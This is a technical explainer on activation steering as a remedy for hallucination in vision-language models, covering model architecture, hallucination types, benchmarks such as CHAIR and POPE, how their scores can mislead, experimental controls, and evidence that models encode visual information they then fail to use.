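# Activation steering against hallucination in vision-language models, and how far its gains generalise

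## How vision-language models use an image, and what steering changes

A vision-language model is a language model that receives an image together with text and writes text in reply. People use these models to answer questions about photographs, write captions, and translate text that comes with a picture. The replies read fluently whether or not they are right, and some contain what researchers call hallucination, which is output that the image contradicts or does not support.

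Activation steering, one proposed remedy, leaves the model's trained parameters unchanged and alters the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. It usually does this by adding a vector (a list of numbers) meant to strengthen visual grounding, the dependence of the output on what the image shows. Much of the evidence is new. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviewed 116 works and placed 48 among methods that act on a model's internal states; 29 of these date from 2026. Huang gave steering extra weight in choosing the works, so the count overstates steering's share of hallucination research. Only 21 of the 116 deal mainly with images.

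### From pixels to the next word

A photograph of a park shows a woman in a red coat sitting on a bench and a bicycle leaning against the left end of the bench. There is no dog. A user gives the photograph to a model and asks, "Is there a dog in the picture?"

Most current models have three parts, according to *LRCP* (2026): an image encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder, a neural network, divides the photograph into small squares, or patches, and computes a vector for each one. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, 4,096 in all. Averaging neighbouring patches then shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, so the language model receives the photograph of the park as 256 vectors. Each vector represents a square about 56 pixels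 wide, and a small dog far behind the bench might fill only a fraction of one square.

The projector converts the encoder's vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. In LLaVA, an early and much-copied design that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced, a single matrix does the work:

H = W · Z

Here Z is the encoder's output, W is the trained matrix, and H is a set of vectors, each the same length as the language model's word vectors. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each vector in H enters the input sequence as a visual token. Liu and colleagues first trained W alone, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions, then trained W and the language model together. They did not retrain the encoder in either stage.

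*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a newer, more elaborate design. A two-layer network merges each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token. The model also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the language model's internal vectors at its first three layers. Qwen3-VL therefore adds vectors to its internal states by design, even without steering.

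The language model passes the visual and question tokens, as one sequence, through a stack of layers (34 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3). At each layer it holds one vector per token, called the hidden state or activation. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes each layer as reading this vector, computing something from it, and adding the result back. The running sum is called the residual stream. Some of the additions come from attention heads, modules that carry information from one token's position to another. In a model that generates text from left to right, heads read only from earlier positions, so they must carry information from the image patches to the last token of the prompt for it to affect the answer.

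From the final hidden state at that last token the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it and repeats. The pass in which the model reads the image and prompt, before it writes anything, is the prefill. After that it writes one token at a time, and the probability of a whole reply is a product:

p(reply | image, prompt) = p(y₁ | image, prompt) × p(y₂ | image, prompt, y₁) × …

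The probability of each token depends on the tokens already written. If a caption of the park mentions a dog in its first sentence, that mention becomes part of the input for every later prediction.

### Kinds of hallucination

*HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025), a dataset of about 155,000 texts with labels on the hallucinated words, divides hallucinations into four kinds. An object hallucination names something that is not in the image, as in "A dog lies under the bench" when there is no dog. An attribute hallucination gives a real object the wrong property, as in "The woman's coat is blue" when the coat is another colour. A relation hallucination states a false link between two objects that are both in the image, as in "The woman is riding the bicycle" when she is not riding it. A scene hallucination gets the setting wrong, as in "A sunny beach" when the photograph was taken somewhere else.

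*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) uses a different scheme, with only three levels (object, attribute and scene). It counts a wrong number of objects as an object error, and mistakes about relations or events as scene errors. Under this scheme, the sentence about riding the bicycle contains a scene error rather than a relation error, so two papers that both report a drop in "scene hallucination" may have counted different mistakes.

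A model may also add details that the image neither shows nor rules out, such as "She is waiting for a friend." This is a hallucination under the definition above even if it is true, because nothing in the photograph supports it. Graders will find it much harder to judge than the dog, which they can check against a list of the objects in the picture. Two common benchmarks, POPE and CHAIR, score only objects.

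### The language prior

Why would a model report a dog in a park without one? One answer is that dogs, parks and benches turn up together in text. The language prior is what the model would say from text patterns alone, without the image. Park and colleagues write the harmful case as an inequality,

P(A_hal | Q) > P(A | Q),

meaning that the question Q by itself makes the hallucinated answer more probable than the correct answer A. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, showed the prior at work with a photograph of a black banana among other fruit. As they added noise to the image, the probability of "black" fell and the model moved to "yellow" and "green".

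Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, measure how strongly the text alone favours a wrong answer. The model fills the blank in a sentence such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach", given a photograph in which the women play soccer and some men play volleyball. Without the image, the model prefers "volleyball". The score is the probability of that text-only guess divided by the combined probability of the guess and the correct word. If the text alone gave "volleyball" 0.6 and "soccer" 0.2, the score would be 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Across 2,839 items, higher scores went with fewer correct completions in all five open models tested.

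In the cases where Gemma 3 4B kept its wrong text-driven word after receiving the image, it was also asked about the image directly. It correctly answered 92.9% of questions whose right answer was yes, such as "Is soccer being played in the image?", but only 16.1% of questions whose right answer was no, such as whether the women were playing volleyball. The high score on the first set could mean that the visual evidence reached the model but did not determine its original answer, which is the situation steering would suit best. However, some of that score may reflect a tendency to say yes.

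A model's prior knowledge does not always override the image. In *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), models shown an object in an unusual colour and asked "What color is this" object were right more than 80% of the time. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), however, reports 2.12% average accuracy for five models that had to count the legs of animals with one extra leg. A likely reason for the gap is that colour fills a region, while an extra leg is thin and the model has to count it. If the encoder never extracted the extra leg, giving the image more weight will not recover it.

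Two further cases show that more reliance on the image is not always better. The models in *Pixels Versus Priors* did badly when asked what colour most objects of a kind are while shown one of an unusual colour, because they followed the image instead of using general knowledge. Some hallucinations also start in the image. Park and colleagues give the example of a model that describes a lemon as purple because there is an eggplant beside it. The equivalent in the park example would be a model calling the bicycle red because of the red coat.

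### Adding a vector to a hidden state

The basic steering operation is one addition:

h' = h + αv

h is the hidden state of one token at one layer, v is the steering vector, of the same length, and α is the steering strength. The vector usually comes from contrastive pairs, which are inputs or answers that differ in the property of interest (a caption that fits the image and one with an invented object, say), by subtracting the hidden states of one from those of the other.

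A model small enough to work by hand shows the effect. Suppose that the hidden state has two numbers and that the model can continue in only two ways, "dog" or "no dog". The first number is the logit for "dog" and the second is the logit for "no dog". For the park photograph, let h = (2, 1). To get probabilities, the model raises e to each logit and divides by the total:

P("dog") = e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73

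So the unsteered model hallucinates a dog. Steering with v = (−1, 1) and α = 1 moves the hidden state to (1, 2), and P("dog") falls to 0.27, while P("no dog") is 0.73. Doubling α moves the state twice as far, to (0, 3), and P("dog") drops to 0.05.

The same vector also acts on photographs that do contain a dog. Give one of those the hidden state (3, 0.5):

| α | Park without a dog: h' | P("dog") | Park with a dog: h' | P("dog") |
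|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 0.73 | (3, 0.5) | 0.92 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 0.27 | (2, 1.5) | 0.62 |
| 2 | (0, 3) | 0.05 | (1, 2.5) | 0.18 |

At α = 1 the model answers correctly for both photographs. At α = 2 it answers that there is no dog in the photograph that has one. Someone who tested only on photographs of parks without dogs would conclude that α = 2 is the better setting. This v pushes the model towards "no" whatever the photograph shows. A vector that increased visual grounding would lower the score for "dog" when the photograph has no dog and leave it high when there is one. Whether real steering vectors do this has to be tested.

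Unlike the toy, real models have hidden states with thousands of numbers, and the steering vector is normally added partway through the layers. The remaining layers transform the result, so doubling α need not double the change in the logits. Huang distinguishes editing the last token of the prompt, which directly affects the first word of the reply, from repeating the edit at every new token. A third option is to edit the stored information about the prompt that attention heads use later, which changes the information available for every subsequent word. Static steering uses the same vector and strength for every input, whereas input-dependent steering chooses the vector or the strength for each input or token, which is one way to avoid the problem in the table.

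### Where steering came from, and two things it is not

Steering of language models began with text-only models, though researchers had already made faces smile in image generators by shifting an internal vector along a "smile" direction. Early steering vectors for text needed a separate optimisation run for each target. Activation addition, from Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, needs no optimisation. It subtracts the hidden states for one prompt ("Hate") from those for another ("Love") and adds the scaled difference to a new run. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%. Inference-time intervention, the method of Li and colleagues, shifts only selected attention heads, by α standard deviations along a direction that separates true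 from false answers. It raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a small chat model, from 32.5% to 65.1% on a test built around common misconceptions, but helpfulness fell as α grew. Contrastive activation addition, from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averages the difference over hundreds of prompt pairs to reduce noise. On their multiple-choice hallucination questions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the hallucinating answer an average probability of 0.54. Adding the vector raised that to 0.78 and subtracting it lowered it to 0.42, so steering increased hallucination more than it reduced it in this test. Large multipliers made the model's free text worse.

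Fine-tuning aims at similar changes by further training, which alters the model's weights. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Weights to Activations* that steering, unlike fine-tuning, is reversible, because setting α to zero restores the original model. Steering also takes less computing time. Panickssery and colleagues needed ten minutes on two graphics processors to fine-tune on 1,000 examples, and under five minutes on one processor to make a vector. But steering requires access to the model's hidden states, which a user who can only send prompts to a company's server does not have. Ostermann and colleagues also warn that a push meant for one behaviour can disturb others, because one direction in a hidden state can serve several concepts.

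Contrastive decoding is easier to confuse with steering, since it too works while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. It acts later, on the output scores. In the version of Leng and colleagues, the model processes the prompt with the clean image and again with a noisy copy, and combines the two sets of logits:

p = softmax[(1 + a) · z_clean − a · z_noisy]

Softmax is the conversion from logits to probabilities used above, and a sets the strength of the subtraction. In the toy example, the clean park image gives logits (2, 1). Suppose noise strengthens the prior and changes them to (3, 0.5). With a = 1, the combined logits are (1, 1.5), and P("dog") falls from 0.73 to 0.38 without any change to the hidden states.

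Steering experiments need identical decoding settings for the steered and unsteered model, because the effect of different settings can be mistaken for a gain from steering. This problem arose with contrastive decoding. Leng and colleagues reported gains of up to 7.4 points on POPE, but their method discarded any token much less probable than the leading one, while their baseline sampled without this rule. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) finds that contrastive decoding does not reduce object hallucination, and that in free-form text the improvement came from the discarding rule, which pushes the model towards always choosing its most probable token.

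### Whether a gain carries over

How useful steering is depends on whether it reduces hallucination and whether a gain on one benchmark carries over to other images, tasks, languages and models.

Steering can "carry over" to a new setting in two ways. In vector transfer, a vector made in one setting works unchanged in another. In method transfer, the same recipe works in the new setting with a vector recomputed there. Panickssery and colleagues made vectors from the base version of Llama 2 7B and added them to the chat version, where they still had a clear effect, especially between layers 10 and 15. This is an easy case of vector transfer, since the chat model is the base model after more training. They also found method transfer when they ran their recipe separately on the 7B and 13B chat models and it worked on both.

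A steering vector may not transfer directly between less closely related models, because their hidden states can differ in size. According to *ReLoop-UME* (2026), a hidden state has 1,536 numbers in Qwen2-VL-2B and 2,048 in Qwen3-VL-2B, so a vector from one cannot be added to the other without conversion. Qwen3.5-2B also has 2,048, so its vectors can be added to Qwen3-VL-2B's hidden states. But Qwen3.5-2B has 24 layers rather than 28, most of its layers use a different kind of attention, and the same direction may not mean the same thing in both models.

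In method transfer, the user makes a new vector for each setting, which requires fresh examples and a new choice of layer and strength. If the new vector works, that is not evidence that the old one would have. More generally, Huang argues that transfer to a new topic, model or stage of processing needs its own test, separate from how well a vector fits the examples used to make it. For example, a vector made from yes-or-no questions about dogs might do nothing when the model translates "She is sitting by the bank" into French and has to use the photograph to choose between *rive* (a riverbank) and *banque* (a financial bank).

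## How hallucination is measured, and how a score can mislead

Researchers usually measure hallucination by asking the model to describe an image and checking the description against a list of what the image contains, or by asking it yes-or-no questions with known answers. The first kind of score can improve just because the model writes shorter descriptions, and the second just because it says no more often. A steering vector can cause both changes.

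### Checking captions against a list of objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, which has one score per sentence (s) and one per object instance (i):

CHAIRs = captions that name an absent object / all captions

CHAIRi = mentions of absent objects / mentions of all objects

Lower scores are better for both. The photographs come from MSCOCO, also called COCO, a public collection in which annotators marked objects of 80 kinds. A program finds the object words in a caption, matches synonyms ("player" counts as a person), and checks each object against the annotations and the captions people wrote for the same photograph.

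In one example, a photograph shows a woman on the phone, with no bench. The caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" names three objects, one of them absent, so its CHAIRi is 0.33 and its CHAIRs is 1. The caption "A woman is talking on a cell phone" scores 0 on both. CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, was higher for the caption with the bench (0.87 against 0.54), so the field needed a separate measure of hallucination.

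The park photograph from the previous section contains three COCO objects: a person, a bench and a bicycle. The table shows scores for four captions of it. Recall, in the last column, is the share of these three objects that the caption mentions.

| Caption | Objects counted | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman in a red coat sits on a bench next to a bicycle, with a dog at her feet. | person, bench, bicycle, dog | 1 | 0.25 | 3/3 |
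| A woman in a red coat sits on a bench next to a bicycle. | person, bench, bicycle | 0 | 0 | 3/3 |
| A woman in a red coat. | person | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| A woman in a blue coat rides a bicycle past a bench. | person, bicycle, bench | 0 | 0 | 3/3 |

The third caption shortens the first, dropping the dog but also the bench and the bicycle. Both its CHAIR scores are a perfect zero, the same as for the second caption, which drops only the dog. The fourth caption also scores zero, although it gets the coat's colour wrong and invents a bicycle ride, because CHAIR does not cover attributes or relations. An invented fountain would not count either, since fountains are not among the 80 kinds of object.

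Real captions show the same effect of length. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". The second request made the average caption about 40% longer and raised CHAIRs from 32.7% to 62.7%. On CHAIRi, LLaVA went from slightly better than another model to slightly worse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, cut replies off at different points and found that longer replies covered more of the objects but also contained more hallucinations. Invented objects appeared mostly in the middle and later parts of the replies, so a method that only makes the model stop earlier will lower CHAIR.

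CHAIR figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) reports a CHAIRs of 21.6% for LLaVA-1.5 7B with greedy decoding, where the model always takes its most probable token. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* reports 50.0% for the same model and decoding, after asking for a detailed description and allowing up to 1,024 tokens. Different prompts or length limits are the most likely reason for the gap, which is larger than most of the improvements either paper examines.

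### Yes-or-no questions

Li and colleagues proposed POPE, short for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, partly because CHAIR moved so much with the prompt. They took 500 COCO photographs and wrote six questions for each, all of the form "Is there a bicycle in the image?" Three ask about objects that are there and three about objects that are not. The absent objects come from one of three sources, which gives three versions, or splits, of the test:

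- random: any absent object, such as a giraffe in the park photograph;
- popular: the absent objects that are most frequent in the whole collection;
- adversarial: the absent objects that most often appear alongside what is in the photograph, as a dog might with a person and a bench.

The three splits share the same "yes" questions. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a later version that adds two image collections, A-OKVQA and GQA, for 27,000 questions in all.

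POPE has four main measures. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of the present objects to which it says yes. F1, the headline score, combines the last two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If half the correct answers are yes, a model that always answers yes has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 66.7%. MultiModal-GPT, an early model, answered yes to every question on two of the splits, and LLaVA answered yes to 99% of the adversarial questions.

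Li and colleagues found that LLaVA's F1 on POPE varied only from 66.7% to 68.7% across four wordings of the question, while its CHAIRi varied from 10.5% to 18.8% across four wordings of the caption request. This is weak support for POPE's stability, because a model that almost always says yes, as LLaVA did, will score near 66.7% however the question is worded. Their comparison of POPE answers with free captions is better evidence for POPE, because MiniGPT-4, whose answers were more balanced, said no to 1,445 objects and mentioned only five of them in its captions.

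A change in how often a model answers "yes" can look like a reduction in hallucination. Suppose a test has 100 questions about objects that are in the image and 100 about objects that are not, and a steering vector lowers the model's preference for "yes" by the same amount on every question, whatever the image shows.

| Push towards "no" | Right "yes" answers | Wrong "yes" answers | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Yes-rate |
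|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90 | 30 | 80% | 75.0% | 90% | 81.8% | 60% |
| small | 80 | 12 | 84% | 87.0% | 80% | 83.3% | 46% |
| medium | 72 | 8 | 82% | 90.0% | 72% | 80.0% | 40% |
| large | 60 | 4 | 78% | 93.8% | 60% | 73.2% | 32% |

The small push removes 18 hallucinations but loses 10 real objects, and it improves accuracy, precision and F1. With the medium push, accuracy is still above the starting point but F1 is below it, so a paper could claim success or failure depending on which score it reports. Precision rises with each larger push. The vector adds no information about any image, and the small push helps only because this model answered yes too often to begin with.

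Yin and colleagues found this pattern in contrastive decoding, but in the opposite direction. On the COCO random split, LLaVA-1.5 7B answered yes to 39.2% of the questions, though yes was correct for 50%. Visual contrastive decoding, the noisy-image method of Leng and colleagues, raised the yes-rate to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On GQA's adversarial split, the model already answered yes too often, at 54.0%. The method raised the yes-rate to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

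They then built two sham methods that could not reduce hallucination. One added an instruction to answer yes if possible. The other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close, and it reached 89.6% on the COCO random split, higher than contrastive decoding. Captions have no yes/no balance to correct, and contrastive decoding made hallucination worse in them, raising CHAIRs from 21.6% to 25.4%.

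*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* replaces the correction with a single constant, added to the preference for "yes" on all 9,000 COCO questions. The best constant gave 86.86% accuracy, against 85.49% for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods tested. The paper chose that constant using the test questions, but fitting one number to 9,000 questions carries little risk of overfitting. Steering vectors may not share the faults of contrastive decoding, but they can shift the yes/no balance just as easily, and readers cannot detect that shift from a POPE score alone.

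Scoring questions in groups makes the shift easier to notice. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues, 2026) pairs each true statement about an image with two plausible false ones and counts how often a model that accepts the true statement also accepts a false one. AIN, a model built for Arabic, accepted 97% of the true statements in dialectal Arabic, and in 79% of those cases it also accepted at least one false alternative. Fanar, another Arabic-focused model, had a lower rate of this error but also rejected more of the true statements. A low error rate is therefore a good result only if the model still accepts most true statements.

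### Errors in POPE's answer key

POPE takes its correct answers from COCO's annotations, some of which are wrong. For *RePOPE* (2025), Neuhaus and Hein had two people recheck every object in POPE's 500 photographs. Where POPE's answer was "yes", 9.3% of the labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Where it was "no", 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. The original annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, and had missed people in the background.

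Most of the errors are false "yes" labels, which favour models that often answer yes. InternVL2.5-26B, with a yes-rate of 54.0%, had the best average F1 of 17 models on the original labels but came tenth on the corrected ones. The larger InternVL2.5-78B, with a yes-rate of 43.7%, rose from twelfth to second. A steering vector that stopped a model from calling the scooter a motorcycle would likewise lower the model's score on the original test.

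For strong models, much of the error that POPE still counts comes from wrong labels. *SpecLook* (2026) presents a system that decides where in an image a model should look. The paper examines 234 answers that the system gave after a single view and that POPE marked wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these are right, 41 are dropped as ambiguous, and 56 are real mistakes. A one-point gain for a strong model may therefore partly reflect agreement with wrong labels, although label errors affect a comparison only where the steered and unsteered models answer differently. However, RePOPE no longer contains equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, so Neuhaus and Hein advise care with its accuracy figures.

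### Attributes, relations and free text

AMBER extends both approaches beyond COCO's 80 kinds of object. Wang and colleagues annotated 1,004 images with 337 kinds, including background such as floors and carpets. For free text, the model receives the prompt "Describe this image." If R is the set of recognised objects in its reply and A is the set that annotators marked in the image, then

CHAIR = 1 − |R ∩ A| / |R|

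Cover = |R ∩ A| / |A|

Cover is object recall, the share of annotated objects that a model names. A third score, Hal, is the share of replies with any hallucinated object, and a fourth, Cog, is the share of mentioned objects that annotators had listed in advance as likely hallucinations. Cover captures omissions, which CHAIR does not measure. Qwen-VL hallucinated in 23.6% of its replies and GPT-4V in 30.7%, but Qwen-VL named only 49.4% of the annotated objects, against 67.1% for GPT-4V.

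AMBER tests attributes and relations only through yes-or-no questions, and the only relation it tests is direct contact. For example, the answer to "Is there direct contact between the woman and the bicycle?" is the same whether she is riding the bicycle or leaning on it. AMBER computes precision and recall for "no" answers, so making a model answer "no" more often tends to raise its recall on AMBER and lower it on POPE. The correct answer to all 4,924 of AMBER's questions about the existence of objects is "no", so a model that always answered "no" would get them all right.

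Hallucination researchers use a few parts of MME, a general benchmark. *Generate, but Verify* (2025) uses the questions on existence, number, position and colour, while *Logical Closed Loop* (2024) uses only those on existence, so two papers that report a gain on "MME" may have tested different abilities. Most answers are yes or no, so the problem of balance recurs, and MME does not test for errors that appear only in longer text.

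*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes HallusionBench as covering errors from the language prior and errors from visual illusions. An illusion misleads a model that relies on the image. A steering vector that increases visual grounding could therefore lower the illusion part of the score, and the combined score would not show why. HallusionBench, too, leaves out free-form description.

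MMHal-Bench, from *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), tests free-form answers, including answers about attributes and relations, but another language model has to judge them. Zhao and colleagues point out that it has only 96 items and a single judge. Their own decoding method scored 3.55 on it, against 1.69 for the best rival, yet was a point less accurate than ordinary beam search on POPE's adversarial split. Beam search keeps several candidate texts at once and returns the best. They suspect that the judge may give higher scores to their method's cautious style.

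None of these tests measures translation, which has metrics of its own.

### Right answers without the image

A model can also score well by using clues in the text. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, tested four frontier models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images, and without telling the models that anything was missing. On average, accuracy without the images was 70% to 80% of accuracy with them. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks, with medical tests at the upper end.

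The ratio doesn't correct for guessing, so it overstates how much the text reveals about the answers. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has only yes-or-no questions. On that benchmark, a model that was right 80% of the time with the images and guessed at random without them would keep 62.5% of its accuracy (50/80), despite learning nothing from the text.

Another experiment in the same study avoids this objection. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, it outperformed all the frontier models they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of those questions must contain a lot of information about the answers.

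Asadi and colleagues also tried to clean three benchmarks by deleting every question that any of three models answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of the questions. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images with five options per question, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. This suggests that the filter also selects questions whose wording points towards a wrong answer, so the cleaned score is not a reliable measure of the model's visual ability. They recommend using cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

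POPE, unlike the six, is a hallucination benchmark, but it also has textual clues. In its popular split, the absent objects all come from the most frequent kinds, so the answer to a question about a rarer object, such as a giraffe, is nearly always "yes".

A better benchmark score therefore shows that steering changed the answers in a way the scoring rule rewards. The cause may be greater visual grounding, but it may equally be shorter captions, a different balance of answers or better use of textual clues. Further experiments are needed to distinguish between these causes.

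### Controls for a steering result

Adding any large vector to a hidden state disturbs the model, which might by itself shorten its captions or bias its answers. The natural control is to add several random vectors of equal size at the same layer, to the same tokens and with the same strength. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* includes a similar test for decoding. With contrastive decoding, LLaVA-1.5 7B had a CHAIRs of 57.2%. Replacing the contrastive correction with random noise of matched size lowered it to 51.4%, close to the 50.0% of plain greedy decoding. That noise acted on the output scores, so the result does not test steering vectors, but it shows how far a meaningless change can move the metric.

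CHAIR scores should be read alongside object recall and caption length, which is why *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports recall. If steering shortens captions, a fairer comparison truncates both sets of captions to the same length or adjusts the score for length. Zhao and colleagues divided CHAIRs by average caption length and found that their method was barely better than beam search on LLaVA-1.5, at 0.60% against 0.62%, and worse than an older method on Shikra, at 0.74% against 0.59%. Damage to fluency or other abilities needs separate tests, because recall and length do not capture it.

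For yes-or-no tests, the equivalent is the yes-rate before and after steering. Yin and colleagues also ask researchers to report how many correct answers a method turns wrong. In the POPE table above, that number would show that the small push gained four points but made the model miss 10 real objects it had correctly identified before.

Removing the image tests whether the gain depends on it. Let U be the accuracy of the unsteered model and S that of the steered one, each measured with and without the image:

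visual gain = (S_with − U_with) − (S_without − U_without)

Suppose steering raises accuracy from 80% to 84% with the image. The visual gain is four points if accuracy without the image stays at 55%, but zero if that also rises, to 59%. The experimenter should leave the image out without mentioning it, because GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares the answers with and without the image for each question.

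Swapping the image is a stricter test and still gives the model a normal input. The experimenter can replace the park photograph with one that contains a dog and ask the same question, so that the correct answer is now "yes". This exposes a vector that merely favours "no", like the one in the previous section's toy example.

The remaining control is to choose the layer and strength on one set of images and report results on another. Trying five strengths at each of 20 layers gives 100 settings, and the one that scores best on the test questions will look better than it is, because scores vary by chance. If about half the captions contain a hallucination, a CHAIRs score from 500 captions has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. An accuracy of 85% on the 3,000 questions of one POPE split has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Zhao and colleagues chose their default settings on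 a separate validation set and kept them for every model and benchmark.

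## Evidence that models encode the image but fail to use it

Steering can only work with information that the model already holds. When a model wrongly reports a dog under a bench in a photograph, the error has two possible explanations. In a perception failure, the image encoder or the early layers lose the evidence, so the hidden states do not distinguish a bench with a dog under it from a bench without one. In a use failure, the hidden states contain the evidence, but the model answers from its language prior anyway.

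The two explanations predict different results from steering. Suppose a photograph with a small dog and one without a dog produce the same hidden state h. Steering turns both into h + αv, so the model still gives both photographs the same answer, whatever v and α are. If the hidden states differ but the later layers don't use the difference, a suitable vector could make those layers use it, and the model could then get both photographs right.

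*To See or To Please* (2026) further divides failures to use the image. In a "language shortcut", the model encodes the image but does not use it. In "visual sycophancy", the image changes the output probabilities, but not enough to change the answer. Modest steering seems more likely to help in the second case.

### Reading the evidence out of hidden states

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, tested for perception failure by trying to reconstruct images from the hidden states of three small open models. They trained a second network, using only ordinary photographs, to turn the final-layer hidden states of the image tokens back into pictures. They then gave the models pictures from *Vision Language Models are Biased* of animals with the wrong number of legs. All three models scored close to zero when asked to count the legs.

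Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures. The pictures kept the abnormal number of legs in 97.8% of cases for Gemma-4-E2B and Qwen3.5-4B, and in 93.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The drawing network was trained only on normal animals, so if it had filled in the legs from its training, it should have drawn the normal number. Smaller tests on colour, size and weight, with 50 images each, gave rates of 92% to 98%.

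The extra leg therefore usually reaches the language model, so the encoder is an unlikely cause of those counting errors. But the legs still have to be counted, and the redrawn pictures do not show that the model ever worked out the answer.

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs, then looked for the answer in the models' image tokens. At every layer, they ranked the words in the vocabulary by applying the model's final output step to the tokens covering the object (a technique called the logit lens). If "red" ranks above the other colour words in the tokens covering a traffic light, those tokens hold evidence for red. Using a small classifier that combined the rankings from all layers with a check that the model had located the object, they found evidence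 for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

Such a classifier can also find evidence that is not there. To allow for this, Veikherman and colleagues added noise to the object and ran the classifier again:

lower bound = 1 − (share of errors with no evidence found) / (share with no evidence found after adding noise)

This gave 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The bound holds if the classifier detects nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as it does on the noisy images.

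The experimenters then made every text token attend more to the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the classifier had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, but about three quarters of the supposedly fixable errors remained, even though they had supplied the object's location.

Steering has had a similarly modest effect. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian et al., 2026) tested ten models on pictures such as a blue banana. The hidden states for the blue banana differed from those for a yellow one by about as much when the model wrongly answered "yellow" as when it answered "blue". Simple classifiers could read the colour shown from the hidden states equally well in both cases. Steering three of the models along the average difference between altered and normal pictures raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.4 points,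 and a more elaborate version gained up to 3.8. The best result removed 29% of a model's errors. These figures are for the best of five layers, and because the test pictures had altered colours, a vector that simply made the model more likely to name unusual colours would also have scored well.

### Following the image on request

To measure use failures directly, Li and colleagues built WhatIfVis, a benchmark of 3,049 questions about pictures that contradict general knowledge. One picture shows the Eiffel Tower in a desert, and the question is what surrounds the tower. The model answers each question twice, once after "Consider only the image" and once after "Ignore the image". It gets credit only if it prefers the right answer both times:

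paired accuracy = (1/N) Σ [p(desert | consider) > p(city | consider)] × [p(city | ignore) > p(desert | ignore)]

N is the number of questions, and each bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. "Desert" stands for the answer supported by the image, and "city" for the answer favoured by the prior. A model that always follows the image, or always follows its prior, scores zero. Tossing a coin each time would give 25%.

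Six open models, two each from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families, preferred the image's answer 45.7% of the time on average when told to use the image, and the prior's answer 68.9% of the time when told to ignore it. They did both on an average of 14.7% of questions. Together, these figures imply that on about 85% of questions the instruction did not change which answer the model preferred.

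When a sentence stated the same odd fact in place of the picture, paired accuracy was 43.4%. The models ignored the sentence about as well as they had ignored the picture (69.5%), but followed it far more often (73.9%) than they had followed the picture. Some of that gap may arise because the models have to interpret the picture, whereas the sentence states the answer.

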